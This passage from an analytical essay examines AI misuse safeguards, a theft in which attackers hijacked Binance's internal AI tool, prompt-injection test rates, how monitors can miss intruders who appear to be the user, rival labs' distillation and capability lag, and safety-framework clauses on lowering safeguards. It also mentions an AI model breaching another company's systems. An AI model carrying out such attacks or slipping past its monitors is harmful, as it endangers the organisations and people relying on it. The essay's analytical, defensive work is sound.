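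Developers have since widened their monitoring. The GPT-5.6 safeguards include automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across several conversations, and OpenAI worked on this further for Astra. This should help against someone who splits a project across many conversations with the same company. But the company still can't see what that person asked a different model, and the questions it does see might be ones an innocent biology student would ask.

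Attackers can also stay with the same model but get better access to it. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security professionals a less restricted service. OpenAI tested whether Astra would write a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which defenders also need, and reported a completion rate of 2.4% with standard safeguards and 92% with the defenders' settings. But even with those settings, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cybersecurity requests.

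Still, for an attacker who wants that help, a stolen password for an approved account could be more useful than weeks of looking for a bypass. OpenAI evidently expects this, since it requires extra account security from individual members and restricts access in high-risk places. A test of how often Astra refuses under standard settings doesn't measure how easily someone could steal such an account, which depends on the account holders' habits.

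### Attacking an AI system that the victim uses

In October 2026, thieves used one of Binance's own AI tools to steal about $6.3 billion in digital assets from the company, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea, which denies it. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports the company's preliminary findings, and Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* reports them with more of the chronology.

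The attackers began in June, when an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installation file. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and changed the affected passwords. By then the attackers had learned his job and who his colleagues were. In September they invited another employee to a fake job interview and had him download a coding exercise that gave them access to his work computer.

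On 20 October they used that computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One of the engineers had permission to deploy software inside the exchange's systems. Nine days later the attackers used the stolen permission to reach the service that authorises transfers, and moved 233 million units of the currency XRP in one four-minute burst. Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the total.

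The attackers adapted as they went. Binance made its repair quickly in June, but the attackers kept what they had learned about the staff. The find-and-repair formula leaves this out because it treats each search as if the attackers had learned nothing from earlier ones. The Block also reports that Binance prevented 57 other suspected North Korean attacks during 2026. If there were no further attacks, its defences worked 57 times out of 58, and the one failure led to a $6.3 billion theft.

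On 30 October The National reported that there was no evidence AI had played any part in the attack, and Magalhaes agreed. Binance published its account of the internal tool four days later. Early reports about whether an attack involved AI are evidently unreliable.

*Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, a UA.News article, summarises what Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post about the attack. Segal saw the use of the victim's AI tool as the new element, whereas security specialists more often worry about attackers using their own AI. The rest of the operation relied on an infected installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an engineer's overly broad permissions, and didn't need a language model.

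The AI tool got the attackers from one computer to two others, which thieves could do long before companies had AI tools. If Binance had limited the engineer's permissions, the tool might have gained them much less. The theft is poor evidence that AI models have made criminals more skilled, but better evidence that attackers have started to look for AI tools with access to a company's systems as one more thing to steal.

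The misuse sum also doesn't describe this route. It assumes that attackers choose a model and try to get its help. At Binance, the victim had already chosen the tool and decided what it could reach, and the attackers took over the tool with that access. A developer's finding that its model refuses to help criminals has little bearing on such a case, because the danger comes largely from the access the customer grants.

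Developers do test for one way of hijacking an AI system, prompt injection, in which something the system reads while working, such as a web page or a message from another program, contains instructions meant to divert it. In OpenAI's tests against an automated attacker, the share of these attacks that its model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If the attacks were independent, a system that met a hundred of them would fail to resist at least one about 19% of the time, down from 98%. The improvement is large, although a company whose AI can move money might not accept a 19% risk.

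Binance's problem may not have been weak resistance to prompt injection. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the internal tool, and that flaw could have been in the ordinary software around the model. The attackers also controlled an employee's computer. An AI tool that follows its user's instructions perfectly will also follow those of anyone who has taken over the user's machine, unless a separate check detects that the person has changed.

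The same difficulty affects monitoring. OpenAI has added a system for Astra that watches for actions the user didn't intend, such as transferring sensitive data without authorisation, and can pause the work. The system could miss an intruder whose instructions seem to come from the user. Binance has since tightened its controls on staff devices and expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. This kind of detection doesn't require knowing who typed the instruction.

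### Whether safeguards are still worth having

The measurements indicate that investment in safeguards makes a difference, even though experts can bypass every system they test and attackers can go elsewhere or steal the access they want. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours came after several companies had added layers of filters and monitoring and started to look for universal bypasses themselves. Safeguards improved much less for topics and models that received less investment.

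Results from 2026 support the same conclusion. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity bypasses, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons like this can overstate the newer model's advantage, because OpenAI built some of its fixed test sets from attacks designed to beat earlier models, and it notes that those models naturally do worse on them. Astra's results against automated attackers are stronger evidence. It did better than its predecessors even though these attackers adapted during the conversation and OpenAI had kept them out of its training. In a biology test by the outside organisation SecureBio, the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol.

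A longer bypass time helps because attackers differ in patience. If half of those still trying gave up every two hours, about 94% would last ten minutes but only 9% would last seven hours. The change the institute measured would then stop most attackers, even though the safeguard could still be bypassed. It would stop even more of the unskilled ones, who would need longer than seven hours. A published bypass would undo most of this gain for as long as it worked, so the speed of repair matters as much as the strength of the original safeguard.

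Davies expects attack methods to grow more complex wherever attackers are determined, and thinks defenders are a long way from solving the problem. The AI Security Institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because any capability becomes cheaper to build over time and somebody will eventually offer it without protection. It still argues for safeguards because strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems create an "adaptation buffer", a period between when defenders know about a dangerous capability and when attackers can easily use it. Governments and companies can use that period to strengthen their own protections.

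The buffer's value depends on its length and on how defenders use it. In July 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that defenders had an opportunity that might narrow as models improved. GPT-5.6 had been unable to carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

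## How rival developers reach the same capability

Other AI companies largely determine how long defenders keep an opportunity like that. The *capability lag* is the time between one developer's release of a capability and its appearance in another developer's model. A safety finding that depends on only one developer offering a capability stops being useful after about the length of this lag.

### What a release gives to rivals

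A release proves that something can be done, which is valuable to a company deciding where to spend its money. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026), which analyzes how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power try to keep pace, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Several other developers followed within months, some using several times less computing power. A rival that learns only that a capability is possible has to work out how to build it, and it gets none of the original developer's safeguards.

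Published methods help rival developers reach the same capability sooner. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Developers also publish some of their safeguard methods, but rivals have less reason to copy them. A misuse filter, for example, uses computing power and annoys some customers, whereas a better training method improves the product.

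When a company hires a rival's researchers, it gains knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which experiments failed. Someone who built filters at one company can build them at the next, if the new employer wants them. Epoch AI doubts that hiring helps companies that are behind much, because researchers move in both directions and because OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Even a company that knows exactly what to do must still train a model, which might take three months.

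*Distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, transfers the skill more directly. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics test. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on the same test. One with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%, and 33.8% on a science test. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, are enough to distil R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold.

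A distilled model may learn some refusals if they are in the training data, though a developer who wants a more compliant model can remove those examples. The distilled model can't inherit the original developer's filters, account checks or monitoring, because these run separately from the model. The filters still help, because distillers don't get the blocked answers.

If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can immediately use the same capability, and users can remove any safeguards that come with the weights.

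### How much distillation explains

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also allege that the companies used grey-market resellers to avoid detection and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

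The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in general, but they object that these companies broke the American developers' terms of use and got around their regional restrictions. Distillation also happens between American companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models.

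The agencies say DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies might be including later versions of V3, but then the period they give is wrong.

The agencies make a more specific charge against Moonshot, that it used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. According to ignacyr in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replies that K3 came out only 37 days after Fable 5, too soon to train a leading model. A developer can add distilled data late in training, so the timing does less to rebut the agencies' charge than it would to rebut a claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5's outputs alone.

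Distillation probably doesn't explain all of the Chinese companies' progress. The several-fold saving that Epoch AI estimates wouldn't close a tenfold gap in computing power. Followers probably also have to do their own large-scale training by trial and error, which distillation can't replace.

Better detection of distillation could considerably lengthen the time rival developers take to reach the same capability if distillation is the main way they catch up. If it is one of several ways, better detection would make findings that depend on exclusive access last only a little longer.

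Countermeasures against distillation could also make safety evidence less reliable. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists continuous use without idle periods among the warning signs of distillation, and the agencies suggest, among other measures, secretly sending suspected distillers to a less capable model. An outside safety tester who runs thousands of automated tests can look like a distiller. If the provider secretly gives that tester a weaker model, the results will understate what the stronger model can do.

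### Whether rivals' safeguards hold

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the American government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released with open weights in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even when testers tried publicly known bypasses. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

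GLM-5.2 refused none of the cybersecurity or biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That sounds worse than CAISI's result, but they could both be right if the model refuses mainly when users state a harmful purpose, a safeguard that would stop few serious criminals.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, found that K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. If K3 did learn from Fable 5, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, it gained some of Fable 5's skill without its restraint. According to Just Security, an earlier DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams.

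CAISI is part of the government making the distillation accusations, which is a reason to value the British institute's involvement. CAISI's tests favor the Chinese models in one respect, because they measure how the safeguards perform before anyone removes them.

### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to find the earliest closed model that scored as well and subtract the release dates. The result depends heavily on the test, even for a single model. The figures for GLM-5.2 below come from CAISI, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

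| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index of general ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's measure of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| UK AISI's simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Other measurements fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. A company that applied the general figure to a finding about cyberattacks might underestimate the time it had by two or three months.

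Public benchmark scores can also make rivals look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to tests they have seen.

An average score may hide a gap in the most dangerous capabilities. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best models achieved it in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this gap, which would make sense if filters had kept the most dangerous answers out of the training data.

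Benchmark comparisons can also make an open-weight model look less useful to attackers than it is, because evaluators often switch off a closed model's outer safeguards, which most users can't do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on multistage cyberattacks. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt, but with the settings for approved attack-testing teams, the model completed 34 of 50. An attacker who can neither bypass the safeguards nor get approval would find a much older model without safeguards more useful on those tasks.

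UK AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

### What happened when Anthropic restricted Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, and it warned at the launch that such capabilities would soon spread. The finding that only vetted users had this capability was accurate that day, but how long it stayed accurate depends on how the capability is defined.

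Mythos Preview's lead in solving difficult hacking puzzles lasted weeks at most. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, and CAISI later measured it at 70.5% on a set of these puzzles, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview kept a clear lead on ExploitBench, scoring 57.2% to GPT-5.5's 40.7%. CAISI had switched off GPT-5.5's outer safeguards, so an ordinary user couldn't necessarily get the same help.

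Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. By late July, four public closed models had done it too. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of its ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to release the weights within days. So an open-weight developer's model had completed the same attack less than four months after Mythos Preview, although much less reliably.

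In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June newsletter, Uren (2026) argued that open-weight progress had already made the restriction moot. That was premature, since the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, scored only 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. The claim was more accurate by October, when Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

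Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while it did safety work. By mid-October, GLM-5.3 was nevertheless the leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's cybersecurity ranking. A rival can lengthen the lag by delaying a release, but the original developer can't control whether it does.

Defenders used the time to find and fix flaws. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July.

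Fixing the flaws was much slower in open-source software, which often relies on volunteers. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. The backlog remained on 2 November, when a public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) showed 37,966 possible flaws, of which the company had reported 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629.

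*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited just two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and considers the danger overstated. The low number of exploited flaws is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only published flaws and is weak evidence about the thousands that remain secret and unpatched.

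In the same count, the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between early September and early November, a sign that exclusivity was ending. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first.

Anthropic changed its disclosure policy in November for much the same reason. It had normally given software makers 90 days before publishing a flaw, partly because it assumed nobody else would find the flaw in the meantime. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Anthropic no longer believes this, and that Google's Project Zero is shortening its own deadline in stages. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* now sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, because attackers have become more likely to find the same flaws before they are published.

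### The misuse sum with an unguarded rival

In the invented misuse sum, twenty attackers, a 5% chance of a bypass and two percentage points of added success gave 0.02 additional successful attacks a year. Suppose a rival now releases an equally helpful model with no safeguards, and fifteen of the twenty move to it:

**(5 × 0.05 × 0.02) + (15 × 1 × 0.02) = 0.005 + 0.3 = 0.305**

The total is now about one additional successful attack every three years, up from one every fifty. The red team would still find a 5% chance of a bypass in the original model, and an uplift study would still find two percentage points. The original model's share of the risk has fallen by three quarters.

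This can happen even if the rival's model is worse. If it were half as helpful, the total would still be 0.155. The fifteen attackers' move would reduce the total only if the rival's model were less than a twentieth as helpful, because only one in twenty of them would have got any help from the guarded model. So where partial help is useful, the risk can start to rise well before the rival has caught up. It rises later where an attack needs an ability that only the best models have, such as the one K3 lacked on ExploitBench.

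The lag determines how much of this falls within the period that a safety assessment covers. If the rival's model arrives after six months, each rate applies for half of the first year, and the total is about 0.16 additional successful attacks. If it arrives after three months, the total is about 0.23. An assessor who assumed on release day that attackers would have no alternative all year would have estimated 0.02, which is too low by a factor of about eight in the first case and twelve in the second.

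## When a rival's weaker safeguards become a reason to lower one's own

When the rival in that example released its unguarded model, the first developer kept its own safeguards. Several leading companies have policies that would let them reconsider their safeguards in that situation. They argue that a safeguard achieves less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, so weakening it adds little danger. The amount of added danger depends on what the result is compared with.

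### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

*Absolute risk* is the total risk of a given harm from all sources, including other companies' models. *Marginal risk* is the risk that one model adds, and it depends on the baseline used for comparison. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the London non-profit GovAI, lists several baselines a company might choose: what people can do unaided, the models available in some past year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

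They think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, partly because it is easier than estimating absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has good data on how likely one is, but a tester can give two models the same tasks and see which helps more. They worry about using a competitor's model as the baseline, which is unusual in other industries. An aircraft company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation compares new systems with existing ones, but the standard is the state of the art.

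The choice of baseline can settle the matter by itself. In the example, twenty capable attackers a year use one model or the other, and unguarded help raises the chance that an attack succeeds by two percentage points. If the first developer also drops its safeguards, none of the twenty needs a bypass, and the expected number of additional successful attacks is 20 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year. The increase could be any of these:

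| Baseline | Additional attacks a year at the baseline | Increase to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model exists | 0 | 0.4 |
| First model guarded, no rival yet | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| First model guarded, rival's model unguarded | 0.305 | 0.095 |
| Only the rival's unguarded model exists | 0.4 | 0 |

Dropping the safeguards increases the total by 0.095, and this is the relevant figure because the developer is choosing between a guarded and an unguarded model. A developer that wanted to drop its safeguards could use the last row to argue that its model adds nothing, since without it all twenty attackers would have used the rival's, but that argument compares an unguarded model with no model at all. A guarded model can also be better than none. In the table, it occupies five attackers who would otherwise have used the rival's model, which lowers the total from 0.4 to 0.305.

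### What the policies allow

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer to rivals' models, some only by implication. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Microsoft specifically mentions open-weight models.

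Meta's version counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this would let two companies with equally dangerous models each truthfully say that theirs isn't critical, because the other company's model could enable the same scenario. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

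OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most carefully worded clause. It covers capabilities at two levels: High, which significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which opens a new one. If another developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It may do so only if it

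- judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm",
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. That fairly describes what the clause could permit but leaves out the conditions.

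A less conspicuous passage in the same document has no such conditions. OpenAI's internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it decides whether a release's safeguards are sufficient. So a rival's weak safeguards could make a release look more acceptable without anyone invoking the clause or announcing an adjustment.

OpenAI mostly uses a fixed baseline to measure capability. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' later releases don't make a new model look less capable. But OpenAI lets the baseline move when it decides how much protection to require.

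Under the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. For example, the framework describes the marginal risk of a release as "likely low" if similarly capable models have few safeguards. It doesn't require the company to confirm the comparison rigorously, announce it or stay ahead of the rival. The company can also accept security against theft that only matches what others apply to similar models.

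One sensible restriction is that, for models that could automate AI research, Google's criteria for acceptable deployment risk don't mention rivals' models, although its security criteria still do. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but says the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. These weaknesses matter more when Google is judging a competitor as well as itself.

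Regulators have accepted a narrow form of the same reasoning. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is inferior to at least one open-weight model. This is fairly reasonable, since a thief gains little by stealing a model if a better one is free to download. The argument is weaker if the stolen model is worse in general but better at something dangerous. Given the capability lag, the exemption could apply to some leading closed models within a year of their release. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the EU's rules permit comparisons with competitors for safeguards against misuse.

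### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic began with the strictest position. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version of its policy, from 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. It could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

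In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

The February 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it makes no unilateral promise to meet the industry-wide standard. Anthropic explains that its previous policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable "without regard to" what other developers did. This overstates the change, since the 2024 exception already took other developers into account.

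Anthropic's current policy regulates how the company may use this argument. If Anthropic concludes that industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small share of that risk, it must explain in its regular Risk Report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. It has also promised to say when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is limited.

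Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board, must explicitly approve it too. This makes it harder for two executives to persuade themselves that a poor decision is justified. But all the approvers are still part of the company's own governance, and they may be relying on the same incomplete information about competitors. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that under the structure proposed for Anthropic's flotation, the trust would elect a majority of the board, while the seven founders would control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

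Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it has promised |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will imminently | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
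| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all those with highly capable models, or soon to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard | Strong evidence of this, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

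These commitments can make Anthropic more careful because a rival is careful, which the other companies' clauses can't do. But of the two that involve delay, one applies when Anthropic is far ahead and the other when every relevant competitor is demonstrably careful. Neither applies in a close race with a careless competitor, or one that nobody can assess, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

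### When Anthropic met its own threshold

The definition of "highly capable" became important in November 2026. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The doubling is measured against both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. This is a demanding standard because gains multiply. If a normal year improved effective computing ninefold, a year at double the pace would improve it 81-fold.

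UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company first told investors that no current model had reached the threshold, but that it might get there soon and was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control over development. On 10 November it told them that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic says it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

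Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The difference matters for the competitor commitments, which depend on whether a particular model is highly capable. Anthropic says it has not released such a model. If one is imminent, the promise to delay could already apply, but only with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. That would be hard to establish, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 overtook Mythos Preview on difficult hacking puzzles within a month of its launch.

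The announcement therefore doesn't seem to have obliged Anthropic to slow down. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the day before, and it continued with its share sale. For a model over the threshold, its policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive monitoring of internal AI development and systematic tests of the model's behaviour. At least one external reviewer must examine any Risk Report that covers such a model and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. These are real obligations, but they are much weaker than the 2023 promise to stop if protections weren't ready.

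### When the total risk would stay level

Williams and colleagues divide the reasoning behind these clauses into three steps. The company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. At each step, the company can make errors that favour weaker safeguards.

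Companies find it hard to judge even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published scores, and open-weight models look several months closer to the leaders on public tests than on private ones. Overestimating a rival's model can make a company underestimate the risk it adds by lowering its own safeguards. If the rival's model is really only half as helpful, the total before the first developer acts is 0.155, not 0.305. Once that developer drops its safeguards, all twenty attackers have reason to use the better model, and the total rises to 0.4. The developer has then multiplied the risk by 2.6 while expecting to increase it by about a third.

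The rival's safeguards can be just as hard to assess. A company may keep some of its protections secret, and outsiders who test a model's answers may not see what happens to the accounts of people who keep asking dangerous questions. Even with GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, testers found that the model refused anywhere from most requests to none, depending on how openly malicious the requests were.

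If the company gets both of those judgements right, the total risk of misuse still stays level only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues give three:

- **Awareness:** attackers know that the rival's model can help them.
- **Low switching costs:** they can move to it easily.
- **No complementarities:** using both models together gives them no extra benefit.

They rate the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. A well-known model may attract attackers who have never heard of a more dangerous one, and those attackers may lack the equipment and skill to run an open-weight model.

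In the example, fifteen attackers moved and five stayed. If all twenty had known about the rival's model and found it easy to use, the five would presumably have moved too, since it was equally helpful and had no safeguards. Because they stayed, weaker safeguards would help them, and the total would rise from 0.305 to 0.4, or by 31%. That looks like a meaningful increase, although OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase must be to count as one.

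OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival makes little difference here, because almost any safeguards would satisfy it when the rival has none. If attackers could bypass the first developer's weakened safeguards 90% of the time, those safeguards would still be better than none, but the total would rise by 28% to 0.39.

The harm is greater when the models have complementary strengths, like the pairs that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested. Suppose two such models, both unguarded, together raise an attacker's chance of success by three percentage points instead of two. If all twenty attackers use both, the expected number of additional successful attacks is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, about twice the number when only the rival had dropped its safeguards.

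This reasoning also applies only to misuse. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, and a rival's equally bad chatbot doesn't reduce that harm. A rival's risky model likewise doesn't reduce the risk from a model that might escape human control. If two such models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.99%, and Williams and colleagues think several escaped models might make each other more dangerous. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers AI self-improvement as well as biology and cybersecurity. Google's decision to leave rivals out of its deployment criteria for AI research is easier to defend.

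### Whether anyone has used the clauses

There is no clear public case of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't made one. That silence is weaker evidence about the baseline comparison in its ordinary release decisions, because OpenAI doesn't have to announce that comparison. Anthropic said in its July policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses to improve safety while less careful ones press ahead, had not yet arisen.

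The nearest thing to a test came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability in Astra, a model it was developing. It tightened its controls and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet them. Eleven days later, after another of its models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It reported that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run of that training was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work.

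OpenAI didn't cite rivals' weaker protections in either statement. The episode shows that a leading company will sometimes accept delay and expense without waiting for its competitors. It is weaker evidence about the clause, because Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level, and OpenAI hadn't identified a poorly protected rival at that level. The clause is more likely to matter at lower capability levels, where open-weight models are catching up first.

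The wording of the Preparedness Framework may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. In May, OpenAI had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law, but said there that it would keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework.

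### Should a company match a careless rival?

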